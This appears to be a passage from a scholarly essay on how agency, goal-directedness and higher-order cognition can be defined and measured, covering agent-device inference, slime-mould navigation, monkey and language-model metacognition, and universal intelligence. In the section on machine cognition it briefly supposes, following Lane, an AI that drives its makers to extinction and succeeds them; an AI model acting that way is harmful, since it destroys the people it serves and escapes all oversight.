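In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. A *device* is a rule that links inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An *agent* is a system that an observer describes by the goal it pursues. The observer considers many possible devices and many possible goals, and asks how probable each kind of explanation made the path that the system actually took:

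P(path | device) = Σ w(d) × P(path | rule d)

P(path | agent) = Σ w(u) × P(path | goal u)

Here w is the weight that the observer gave each rule or goal in advance. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to what was in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows more than 10^14 fixed rules. An agent wanted to reach one of the balloons and usually took a best step toward it. The table gives −ln P(path) for each, so a lower number means a better explanation.

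| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, so the path is e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. This puts the probability that the triangle is an agent at about 99.9%. The slow path to the blue balloon also counts as agency, because the balloon is hard to reach and a system without that goal would probably not have reached it.

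For the random path, the method gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but only because it considers just two explanations. Assigning equal probability to the four possible moves would have scored 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, better than either explanation.

The result also depends on how the observer weighs explanations in advance. A natural choice is to give more weight to rules and goals that a shorter computer program can express. But a device's program could contain a general-purpose planner together with a goal, so describing an agent as a device would never take more than a fixed amount of extra code. With enough data, the difference between the two explanations would stop growing. Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider counting a program's running time, or using weights that reflect the observer's own computing power and background knowledge. Such weights would suit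 Dennett's Martians, who could predict behavior without referring to goals, but two observers who watch the same path may then reach different probabilities.

### How much a goal helps

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a utility function predicts behaviour than chance does. Two of them had also worked on the causal test of Kenton and colleagues. They do not assume that an agent always makes the best choice. For a single decision, they predict that an agent will choose an action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes more and more likely. The score uses whichever β fits the behaviour best:

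MEG = max over β of the average of [ln P_β(action taken) − ln(1/n)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and n is the number of available actions. "Maximum entropy" means that the predictions are as random as they can be for an agent with a given level of success, so the model includes only habits for which there is evidence.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, each half the time, and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best model also gives an 80% probability of going toward the cheese. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. For a model that gives each direction a 50% probability, the average is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse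 that always ran away from the cheese would score the same, since its success at avoiding cheese would be just as unlikely to be an accident.

The utility function that best predicts a system's behaviour may not be the one it was built to maximize. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best policies for a grid world with a cliff and a gusty wind. When they widened the goal from one square to three, the score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When an algorithm searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always led to the nearest part of the goal, so it looked like the policy of an agent whose goal was only those squares.

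A related result is that if an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it will look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week. An observer can therefore find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for it, but cannot always tell from the score whether a goal is instrumental or ultimate. The causal test can separate the two, at least in the mouse example.

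### Whether everything maximizes something

Critics have long objected that this approach makes everything an agent. A rock lying on the ground does what it would do if it wanted to lie there. Dennett himself raises the problem with the example of the lectern in his lecture room, which behaves as a rational being would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilized world and wanted to stay there. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), the philosopher Stephen Stich points out that by Dennett's definition, any object is an intentional system if assuming it will behave rationally helps us predict it.

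The mathematical version of the objection is correct. For any behaviour, one can write down a utility function that gives 1 to that behaviour and 0 to everything else. A utility function that gives every outcome the same value is also consistent with any behaviour, because an agent that had it would not care what it did. So we learn nothing about a system if we are told only that it maximizes some utility function.

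Dennett replies that the lectern's supposed desires do not help anyone predict it, because everybody already knew it would stay where it was and he chose the desires to fit. Bayes' rule makes this reply more exact. Suppose an observer thinks a rock might want to be in any of 1,000 places, including where it is now, all equally likely. If the rock could move, it would go somewhere else under 999 of those goals. The agent explanation would then give its staying put a probability of about 1 in 1,000, while the explanation that rocks stay where they are would give it a probability of nearly 1. If the rock cannot move, it will stay whatever its goal is, so knowing the goal would not help predict it. The observer gains nothing in either case by calling the rock an agent.

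The goal-directedness measure gives a similar result. A system scores 0 for any goal that its actions cannot affect. A wind-up toy that always rolls to the right also scores 0 for the goal of reaching cheese, because it rolls toward the cheese only half the time. But any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this trivial result by measuring goals over other variables, such as where the system ends up, and mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative.

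The thermostat remains a borderline case, since "keep the room near the set temperature" and "if the room is too cold, start heating" are about equally simple descriptions of it. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that an observer may use concepts such as wanting only when they connect episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A person who is cold might shut a window, put on a sweater or telephone the landlord, and the desire to be warm explains all three. The thermostat only switches a heater on and off, which one mechanical rule already explains. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) is more permissive, arguing that a theory of agency should cover how thermostats behave as if they were agents, even if they lack some important property of true agents.

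By preferring simple goals or ruling out certain variables, these replies refute the claim that everything is equally an agent. But someone has to decide what counts as simple and which variables to include.

### What depends on the frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such decisions are unavoidable. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to what it encounters. They claim that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice, and they call the set of these choices a *reference frame*.

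- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, who may use it almost as part of the body. One observer might include the stick in the agent and another might not. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could include its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and the choice can change which policy is best for it.
- **Source of action.** When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the movement seems to originate outside the wall. But a causal model can identify the source of an action only among the variables it contains, and models with different variables can disagree about whether there is an agent.
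- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of a 20° room, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.
- **Adaptation.** A program that always gives the same response to the same input changes its output whenever its input changes, so it adapts in one sense. In another sense it never does, because its rule stays fixed.

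Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and say they have not proved it formally. They also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples support. If two frames give different answers about a system, one frame may still be better than the other. The speed of a train depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but there is a correct speed within each frame. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a principle for choosing among frames. If it is, the choice isn't arbitrary, and the result is close to Dennett's position.

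The argument is weakest for boundaries. Several boundaries seem reasonable for a person with a stick, or for a neural network with many layers, but a cell builds its own boundary. An observer may still study the cell together with its surroundings, but that is a decision about what to study.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further than Orseau and colleagues, who assume that the observer already knows what the possible agents and devices are. It argues that there are usually many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and expresses doubt that behaviour could distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

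### The same behaviour from different insides

Two machines could make the same chess move in every position even if one works out the consequences of each move and the other looks up the position in an enormous table. The description "it is trying to win" predicts both machines' moves equally well, so on the predictive view they are agents to the same degree. Dennett accepts this kind of result. He shows that a very different process, which starts with blurred clusters of dots and sharpens their edges, can produce almost the same striped pictures as his first program. He argues that even someone who knows which process made a picture may reasonably ignore the difference and use the simplest description.

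The physical view sometimes gives the same answer as the predictive view. The causal test checks how a system would respond if its actions had different effects, so it tests behaviour over a wider range of situations. If someone changed the rules of chess and told both machines, the first might adjust while the table went on giving the old moves. But the machines would then behave differently, so they would also differ on the predictive view. If they behaved alike under every possible change, they would get the same result on the causal test.

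The views differ on whether a system's own organization must sustain its norms, as Barandiaran and colleagues require. A remote-controlled mouse could move exactly like a living one, and "it wants the cheese" would predict the behavior of both equally well. By their criteria, the living mouse is an agent and the toy is not, because the toy's standard of success belongs to its operator. Someone who holds the predictive view could say that "agent" better describes the toy and its operator together, but only if including the operator improves the predictions.

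Dennett thinks that a system's insides matter in practice. A thermostat's simple mechanism could also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers gave it eyes, some geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, its insides would have to be much more complicated, and it would fit fewer and fewer other jobs. Versatile behaviour is therefore evidence of a rich internal organization, even though the definition does not require one.

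Some researchers also try to combine the views. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, describes how to check whether a machine's internal states work as beliefs. A POMDP is a mathematical model of a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters. The machine passes if its internal states respond to new evidence as rational beliefs would, and if its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. The test depends on internal states as well as outward behaviour, but an observer still has to choose the decision problem.

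### What prediction implies for unity

If agency is only a matter of predicting behavior from the outside, a system's internal divisions matter only when they make it harder to predict as one actor. Lane's Defenders and Explorers, who disagree about their aims but always agree to stay silent and watch, would count as a fully unified actor. A state run by one office and a state run by bargaining would be equally unified if the same goals and beliefs predicted their behavior equally well.

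In one of Orseau and colleagues' experiments, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to another. On a scale where lower is better, the device explanation scores 64.49, an agent with one fixed goal scores 92.14, and an agent that may change its goal scores 30.30. An observer who allowed only a single goal would therefore conclude that the triangle was not an agent. Each change of goal adds a penalty, about ln 51 + ln 4 ≈ 5.3 at step 50, so assuming a new goal lowers the score only if it improves the predictions by more than that. If the goals changed at almost every step, the agent explanation would lose its advantage.

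We cannot tell from the path whether one agent changed its mind or two agents took turns in control. Similarly, if a state's government alternates between two parties, the same record could support describing the state as one actor with changing goals or as two actors in succession. On the predictive view, there might be no further fact about which description is correct, just as there might be none about Ella. Dennett says something similar about people with contradictory beliefs, arguing that the intentional stance does not clearly determine what they believe. If two ministries acted on opposite assumptions about an enemy, there might be no answer to what the state believed.

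An observer can also choose between a simple account with more errors and a complicated one with fewer. A foreign ministry with good sources might predict a rival state better by following its factions. A ministry with little information might do better to treat the rival as one actor and accept some errors, because wrong guesses about the factions would make its predictions worse.

On the physical view, a division can be real long before it affects behaviour. This matters even to someone who cares only about prediction, because a description that has worked so far may fail in new circumstances. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure has this problem, because it scores a system only in the situations it meets, and they suggest that studying a system's mechanisms might help. A state with two rival armies, for example, may look unified for decades and then split during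 a succession crisis. An observer would have needed to know about the armies to see that risk, because the state's foreign policy record would not have revealed it.

The predictive view makes Lane's appeal to simplicity somewhat more plausible, because a simpler explanation can start with more weight in a comparison like that of Orseau and colleagues. But the simpler explanation keeps that advantage only if it predicts well. Nobody has a record of any extraterrestrial civilization's behaviour, so nobody can yet compare how well it would be explained by treating the civilization as one actor or as several factions.

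## Cognition as gaining and using knowledge, and what makes it higher-order

Lane's argument about survival and resources concerns *rational* agents, so it doesn't apply to a thermostat, which can't work out that it should protect its own power supply. Whether bacteria, monkeys or language models are rational agents depends on what counts as cognition and what makes it higher-order.

The psychologists Döbler and Raab (2021), in *Thinking ET*, supplied Lane's definition of cognition, on which every living organism gains, organizes and uses knowledge.

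### Why not "intelligence"?

A telescope can't detect intelligence, so astronomers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) look for signs of technology, such as a radio transmission or a huge structure around a star. Many of them have therefore made do with a working definition on which a species is intelligent if it can engineer technology detectable from another star.

That definition is useful for deciding which instrument to build, but it gives odd results as an account of minds. Humans would have become intelligent some time in the twentieth century, when their transmitters grew powerful enough, though their brains had hardly changed. A civilization that learned to hide all its emissions would no longer count as intelligent. Lane could hardly accept this, since he expects advanced civilizations to conceal themselves.

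Döbler and Raab want to drop the word "intelligence" altogether. Döbler and Carbon explain in *Exopsychology and the human perspective on the extraterrestrial (mind)* that calling something intelligent means grading it by standards drawn from human life. Suppose we define intelligence as success in solving problems. Different species face different problems, and every species alive today has so far solved the ones that threatened its survival. To rank them, a human has to decide which problems count. Saying that an organism has cognition means only that it uses knowledge for its own purposes.

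Döbler and Raab can still consider the human case, because they separate admissible from inadmissible anthropocentrism. It seems fair to ask what humans needed to build a radio telescope and whether others would need it too. But assuming that others would want to build one because we did repeats the mirror-image fallacy.

Döbler and Carbon admit that by replacing "intelligence" with "cognition", exopsychology gives up some sharpness of definition so that its concepts apply more widely. If everything alive has cognition, then cognition doesn't distinguish a builder of telescopes from a mould. Döbler and Carbon therefore say that SETI is looking for agents with *higher* cognition. But "higher" is also a grade, and we still have to say what it measures, so the difficulty they found in "intelligence" partly remains.

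### The case that all life has cognition

Biologists and philosophers had reasons unrelated to extraterrestrials for extending cognition to all life. *The brain is not mental!* contrasts two approaches to studying cognition. In the *anthropogenic* approach, researchers take human thought as the model and examine how much of it other creatures share. In the *biogenic* approach, they start with what any organism has to do to stay alive and work up to humans.

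Pamela Lyon is the best-known advocate of the biogenic approach. In *Reframing cognition* (2021), she and her colleagues call their version basal cognition, and think that studying simple organisms should help to explain how later ones, including humans, do the same or similar things. They argue, roughly, that every organism must find what it needs and avoid what harms it, and that to do so it has to register something about its surroundings, keep some record of it, and act differently as a result. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, is too small to compare the sugar at its two ends very well, so it compares the sugar now with the sugar a few seconds ago, and chemical changes to its receptors store the earlier value. Much of the molecular machinery that brains use is older than neurons. On this argument, if evolution built brains by adapting such machinery, the appearance of neurons would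 mark a new kind of tissue but no more fundamental change.

The weak point is the last step. A gradual series of changes connects a bacterium to a human, so any sharp boundary will be somewhat arbitrary. But this doesn't show that the property extends all the way down, since daylight also fades gradually and is still gone by midnight.

Advocates of basal cognition can reply that cognition comes in degrees and that simple organisms have a little of it. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, try to make this measurable. They suggest that the mark of cognition may be how efficiently a living system searches a space of possible solutions, so a cell and an animal could both be scored. This is a better answer than pointing to continuity, but the score would measure success at a task, not whether the system succeeded by knowing anything.

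### A slime mould and its trail

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould, a single cell with many nuclei that can spread across a whole dish. It has no neurons. Its body consists of many small units that pulse, each at a rate that depends on its surroundings and its neighbours. The units pulse faster near food, and the contents of the cell flow towards it. Salt or light slows the pulsing. As the cell crawls, it leaves behind a thick mat of clear slime.

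In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) tested whether the mould uses this slime as a record of where it has been. They first put 40 moulds into Y-shaped mazes with the same food at the end of each arm but slime on only one arm. All but one of the moulds chose the clean arm. When both arms had slime, the moulds still went ahead and showed no preference, so they avoid slime only when they have an alternative.

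Reid and colleagues used a standard problem from robotics for their main experiment. A robot that always moves toward its goal gets stuck in a U-shaped barrier, because the only way out leads away from the goal. They laid a U of dry plastic on a dish of agar jelly, with a mould on the open side and a well of sugar solution behind the closed end. The sugar spread through the jelly under the plastic and drew the mould into the trap, but the mould would not crawl over the dry surface.

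Half of the 48 slime moulds were tested on clean agar. The others were tested on agar that another slime mould had explored for two days. Slime covered all of this agar, so their own fresh trails did not stand out. Each mould had 120 hours.

On clean agar, 23 of 24 moulds reached the sugar, compared with only 8 of 24 on the coated agar. Those on the coated agar also stayed in the trap longer, covered more distance, and spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already visited. They moved at about the same speed as the others, so the coating had not simply slowed them down.

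The slime coating might still have dulled the moulds' sense of the sugar. To check, Reid and colleagues tested 29 more moulds without the barrier, 13 on clean agar and 16 on coated agar. All but one in each group reached the sugar, with no detectable difference in time. Groups of that size could miss a small effect, but are unlikely to miss one large enough to explain a fall from 23 successes to 8. The coating therefore seems to hinder a mould only when the mould needs to know where it has been.

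The experiment is close to Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test. The coating removes the correlation between slime and where the mould has been, but leaves the mould, the sugar and the barrier unchanged. The mould does much worse without that correlation, so by their standard the information was meaningful to it.

It is less certain whether the trail is a *memory*. The slime in the Y-mazes came from other moulds of the same laboratory stock, so the 39 moulds were avoiding places they had never visited. A mould can apparently detect from the trail that some slime mould has been there, but not whether the trail is its own. If it is alone in a clean dish, any trail it finds must be its own. Reid and colleagues compare the trail with the scent trails of ants, which a whole colony uses as a shared external record. But a memory would be of an unusual kind if its owner could not distinguish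 its own record from another's.

The mould may also store information inside its body. Reid's later review, *Thoughts from the forest floor* (2023), describes how the tubes nearest a food source thicken as tubes farther away shrink. The thickened tubes then influence what the mould does when it meets new food in the same direction.

### The demand for representations

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa would not count the slime trail as part of any cognitive process. In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work, they argue that cognition operates on representations, which are states that stand for something, and that these must have *non-derived* content, meaning content that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. A thought about rain has such content, whereas the ink in a notebook means something only because people read it in a certain way.

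Adams and Aizawa were responding to a different claim. Andy Clark and David Chalmers had imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who writes the address of a museum in his notebook, and had argued that the notebook is part of his memory. Adams and Aizawa replied that the notebook is a useful tool, and that the cognition takes place in Otto's head when he reads it. The slime trail resembles the notebook in many ways, but it is doubtful whether anyone reads the trail as Otto reads his notebook.

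A representation must also be capable of being wrong. A tree's rings correlate with its age, but a tree that fails to grow a ring in a bad year has not made an error. On the coated agar, slime covers ground the mould hasn't explored, so avoiding it no longer helps the mould navigate. If slime moulds evolved to react to slime *because* it marks explored ground, then we can reasonably say the coating misinforms them, and the reaction begins to look like the use of a simple representation. If they avoid slime for an unrelated reason and navigate better only as a side effect, then the reaction isn't useful on the coated agar, but the mould has made no error. The experiment doesn't settle which is true, because it tested what the slime does now, not why the reaction evolved.

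Adams has since proposed a stricter mark of cognition, representational states with *intensionality*, which *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* lists among many candidates. A person can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, although both are Venus, because the two beliefs present the same object in different ways. Nothing in the slime mould's behaviour suggests that it represents an object in more than one way. By this standard plants and bacteria have no cognition, and many animals are doubtful cases.

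Requiring representations explains why digestion isn't a kind of thinking, even though it also responds to its inputs and keeps the organism alive. The biogenic definition has trouble explaining this. But philosophers have never agreed on what gives a state its content. To apply the criterion to a stranger, an observer would also have to look inside the stranger and interpret what was there, which is even harder than the causal experiments that astronomers can't do.

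Lane does not have to decide whether slime moulds have cognition, because a civilization that sends probes between stars surely represents things and would have cognition under either definition. The definition matters more to him in the case of machines.

### Whether a machine can have cognition

Lane considers whether we see no advanced civilizations because their own AI destroys them all. He answers that an AI able to drive its makers to extinction would be a rational agent and would become their successor. A civilization would still exist, so we would still need to explain why we don't see it.

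This answer fails if only organisms can have cognition. The successor would then have no cognition, higher-order or otherwise, so it could not be a rational agent, whatever it built. Lane does not mean the phrase "inherent in every living organism" to exclude machines, but the definition is easy to read that way because he also remarks that cognition is an essential activity of life.

Some people who extend cognition to all life resist extending it to computers. Lyon and Keijzer, in *The Human Stain*, argue against the idea that natural cognition is meaningfully like what happens inside a digital computer. The biogenic definition in *Cognition as Morphological/Morphogenetic Embodied Computation In Vivo* includes acting purposefully to improve the organism's chances of survival. A chess program does not do this, so it would have no cognition under this definition.

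But someone who believes in cognition without brains can also accept that machines have cognitive abilities. Reid's review defines memory as the means by which information is stored and retrieved, and gives the reader's brain and the computer he was writing on as examples.

The simplest repair is to delete the last five words of the definition and say that cognition is the gaining, organizing and using of knowledge by any system. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) gives a set of definitions that likewise don't depend on chemistry or ancestry. A *being* is a system that can both sense and act, and it may be natural or artificial. A *mind* is a functional system that runs on whatever controls the being. An *agent* is a being with a mind and goals, even if the goals are only implicit.

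The repaired definition still leaves it unclear what counts as "gaining" knowledge. Rosenbloom distinguishes learning throughout a lifetime from *pretraining*, in which a system finishes learning before its real work begins. A language model whose weights no longer change can take in a fact at the start of a conversation and use it at the end, but it loses the fact when the conversation is over unless it has a separate store. Lane's definition has no requirement for how long knowledge must last. It would be strange to deny that a person with severe amnesia has cognition, which suggests that short-lived gains ought to count.

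### What counts as knowledge

Most philosophers hold that knowing a fact requires at least a true belief with some good basis. Bacteria don't have beliefs in any ordinary sense, so if all knowledge were of this kind, the claim that all life has cognition would be false. Lane avoids this problem by counting "practical competence as well as true beliefs" as knowledge. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made this distinction famous as the difference between knowing *how* and knowing *that*. For example, a cyclist knows how to stay upright but usually can't explain the physics.

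Competence alone is not enough for knowledge, though, or kidneys would have a great deal of it, since they filter blood very competently. The requirement that knowledge be gained more or less excludes them, because a kidney does not learn to filter from the blood that has passed through it.

The immune system is harder to exclude from this definition of cognition. After an infection, it retains cells that recognize the invader, and it responds faster the next time. It gains knowledge in the practical sense, organizes it and uses it. If this counts as cognition, a human body contains at least two cognitive systems, and the person can report on only one. It can also be unclear what gained the knowledge. An individual bacterium, for example, inherits most of its competence, so if anything learned that sugar is worth swimming toward, it was the lineage, through natural selection.

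The broad sense of "knowledge" also matters to Lane's prediction that an advanced civilization will gather information about others. He makes this prediction partly because societies are unlikely to become and remain advanced unless they value knowledge, in which he includes practical competence. But a society could value skill highly, and keep improving its machines through practice, without any interest in true beliefs about strangers. Lane's prediction depends much more on his other argument, that curiosity seems indispensable to any complex system that must survive in a real environment, than on the definition of cognition.

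### Breadth

Lane calls cognition higher-order if it works effectively in a wide range of situations. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already given a similar idea a mathematical form in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They describe intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and define it as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

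- π is the agent, understood as a rule that links everything it has observed and done so far to what it does next.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It may contain other agents, so social situations are included.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
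- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. Simple environments have short programs.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Υ(π), the agent's score, is the weighted sum.

Suppose there were only four environments, with programs of 2, 3, 3 and 4 bits. Their weights are 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.0625, which add up to 0.5625. A specialist that gets full reward in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.25. A generalist that gets a reward of 0.6 in all four scores 0.6 × 0.5625 ≈ 0.34, which is higher than the specialist's score. So far this agrees with Lane.

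A specialist that gets full reward in the two simplest environments and nothing in the other two scores 0.375, which beats the generalist. The formula rewards both breadth and excellence in simple environments, so we can't tell from the score alone which of them produced it. Someone who cared only about breadth might prefer to use the agent's worst result, or to count the environments in which it does tolerably well.

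The score also depends on the choice of programming language, because a world that takes a long program in one language may take a short one in another. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that for any agent a computer could run, some language brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. This is uncomfortably similar to Abel and colleagues' claim that whether something has agency depends on the frame. Ruling out such languages as contrived would require a definition of "contrived". In practice, nobody can calculate the score, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

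Legg and Hutter's measure is also hard to apply to extraterrestrials because it assumes that the agent wants the rewards its environment provides. A civilization with no interest in those rewards would get a low score however able it was. If Lane is right that we can know nothing of a civilization's ultimate goals, we couldn't tell whether a low score was due to inability or indifference. The formula gives "wide range" an exact meaning and helps show what the phrase implies, but it doesn't supply the threshold that Lane's definition lacks.

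### Thinking about thinking

Döbler and Carbon consider cognition higher-order when it involves metacognition, or thinking about thinking, in which an agent carries out a mental or physical procedure and monitors how it turns out. Anyone who builds a spacecraft plausibly needs some metacognition, if only to notice that a calculation has gone wrong.

Animals can't tell us whether they know what they know, so experimenters let them show it through their choices. In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) tested two monkeys on a touch screen. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then took a test in which it had to pick that picture out of four. On most trials it could decline the test after the wait, before the four pictures appeared. A correct answer earned a favourite food and a wrong one earned nothing, while declining always earned a less attractive food. On the other trials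 the monkey had to take the test.

The forced tests make the experiment informative. Suppose that after a delay a monkey remembers the picture 60% of the time and otherwise guesses, with one chance in four of being right. On forced tests it will be correct 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. If it declines at random, it will also be correct on 70% of the tests it takes. If it can tell whether it remembers, and declines when it has forgotten, it will be correct on nearly all the tests it takes.

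Both monkeys did better on the tests they chose than on the forced ones. After long delays they forgot more and declined more tests, but they stayed fairly accurate on the tests they accepted. They also declined more often when Hampton had shown them no picture to remember.

A sceptic can object that the monkeys learned a rule about an external cue, such as "after a long wait, decline". That rule would explain why they declined more after long delays, but not why they did better on chosen tests than on forced ones after the same delay. Later work has made the objection harder to defend. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that monkeys went on declining sensibly when experimenters changed the task. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed monkeys five pictures one after another and asked which of two had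 come first. The monkeys did worse when the two had appeared close together in the sequence, and they were more likely to avoid those tests.

What the monkeys are monitoring is a separate question. A monkey might respond to a faint memory much as it responds to tiredness, without having any thought *about* its memory. That is enough for metacognition in the sense of monitoring and steering, but "thinking about thinking" seems to require more. Hampton (2019) later made the modest claim that monkeys are "sometimes metacognitive" and that some of this appears to come from introspection.

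Language models can report on themselves fluently, but their reports are poor evidence of metacognition because they learned from a vast amount of human writing about minds. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), Christopher Ackerman therefore used methods from research on animals. In one of his games, a model plays with a teammate whose ability it has observed. It can answer each new question itself or hand it over to the teammate, and it does best if it hands over the questions it would get wrong. In another, the model sees a question it answered earlier, with its answer removed, and is told that the answer was wrong. To avoid repeating that answer, it has to anticipate what it would have said.

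Ackerman found increasingly strong evidence of both abilities in leading models released since early 2024. But the abilities were coarse, depended a lot on context, and seemed different in kind from the human ones. Models of similar general capability also differed in these abilities, which suggests that the later stages of training may matter. As with the monkeys, the model may be responding to how hard a question looks rather than judging its own knowledge.

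Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, got around that problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by changing the model's internal state directly. He identified the pattern of activity associated with a concept, added it to the model while it was processing something else, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The model could not have worked out the answer from the text. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, detecting and naming the concept in about 20% of trials under the most favourable settings. That is more often than chance would explain, but far too rarely to be reliable. Models newer than those tested in 2025 may do better.

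### Reasoning about relations

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli defend a third account in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They accept that many animals notice relations between things, for instance that one object is larger than another or that two objects match. But they argue that only humans can reason about relations *between relations*, especially about the roles that things play regardless of what they look like. For example, a key is to a lock as a password is to an account. The key and the password have nothing visible in common, so one sees the similarity only by comparing what each does to the thing it opens.

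In a standard test, an animal sees a pair of identical shapes, such as two circles, and must choose between two squares and a triangle with a star. None of the shapes recur, so the animal must match "same" with "same". In experiments that Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson published in 2011, a minority of baboons learned to do this after very long training. Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported in 2015 that two crows did it without training on that particular task. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli had already argued that an animal may pass tests like this by responding to how varied a display looks. Two squares look less varied than a triangle with a star, so the animal could be comparing amounts of visual variety without grasping "same" as a relation.

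Their reply seems to me weaker for a display of two items than for one of sixteen, where variety is much easier to notice. It also carries a risk, because a determined critic can always redescribe a success as perception. Still, nobody has shown an animal making a comparison like that of keys with passwords on its own initiative, and it is hard to dispute that humans are far ahead here.

This may be the most relevant of the three accounts for predicting who will build technology. One has to ignore nearly everything about how moons and stones look to see that the moon falls around the Earth as a thrown stone falls toward it. Physics consists largely of such comparisons. A very old lineage might conceivably develop elaborate devices without them, by trial and error, as evolution produced wings.

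The three accounts classify the same systems differently. Hampton's monkeys have metacognition, at least in the modest sense, but on the view of Penn and colleagues they can't reason about relations between relations. The Structure-Mapping Engine, a 1980s computer program by Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner, compares relations but has no metacognition, since it doesn't track how well it is doing. Given descriptions of the solar system and an atom, it matches the electrons to the planets because they play the same role. It also fails Lane's test, because somebody has to write out each description in the right format.

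Rosenbloom defines generality and self-awareness separately. A *general* agent can work appropriately on a broad range of goals, and a *self-aware* agent understands itself to some extent. Each property may help the other. An agent that notices the limits of its knowledge will know when to look for more, and will probably cope with more situations as a result. But showing that the two tend to occur together would require studying many kinds of minds, and nearly all the minds examined so far either evolved on Earth or learned from human writing.

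### Broad but inconsistent

None of the three accounts guarantees the consistent preferences that decision theorists require of a rational agent. Rosenbloom also uses the term more strictly than Lane does. For Rosenbloom, a rational agent chooses the best actions given its sensations, memories and goals.

Humans are the obvious example of breadth without consistency. In an experiment Amos Tversky published in 1969, people chose between gambles two at a time. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00, the next an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75, and so on down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The odds of neighbouring gambles looked nearly the same, so some subjects chose the larger prize. But the odds of the first and last gambles were plainly different, and there the same people chose the better odds. They preferred each gamble to the next one in the series, yet preferred the last to the first.

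No utility function fits those choices, because it would have to assign each gamble a higher number than the next and the last gamble a higher number than the first. Yet the rule behind the choices is fairly sensible, since it saves effort and usually does little harm. The subjects were broadly intelligent, could think about their own thinking, and understood analogies.

People's preferences can also be inconsistent without being circular. Adding an option that nobody wants may change which of two others people prefer, if it makes one of the two look good by comparison. Parrish and colleagues (2018), who looked for this "decoy effect" in rhesus monkeys, point out that it conflicts with rational choice theory, which holds that adding an option should not change the preference between the original two.

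Legg and Hutter's formula helps show how an agent can be broadly capable and still inconsistent. An agent with the highest possible score would maximize expected reward in every environment, so its choices among rewards would be consistent. But an agent can have a very high score without being consistent everywhere. An environment whose shortest program is 30 bits long contributes at most 2^(−30), or about one billionth, to the score, so the agent could keep cycling through the same choices there indefinitely and lose almost none of its score.

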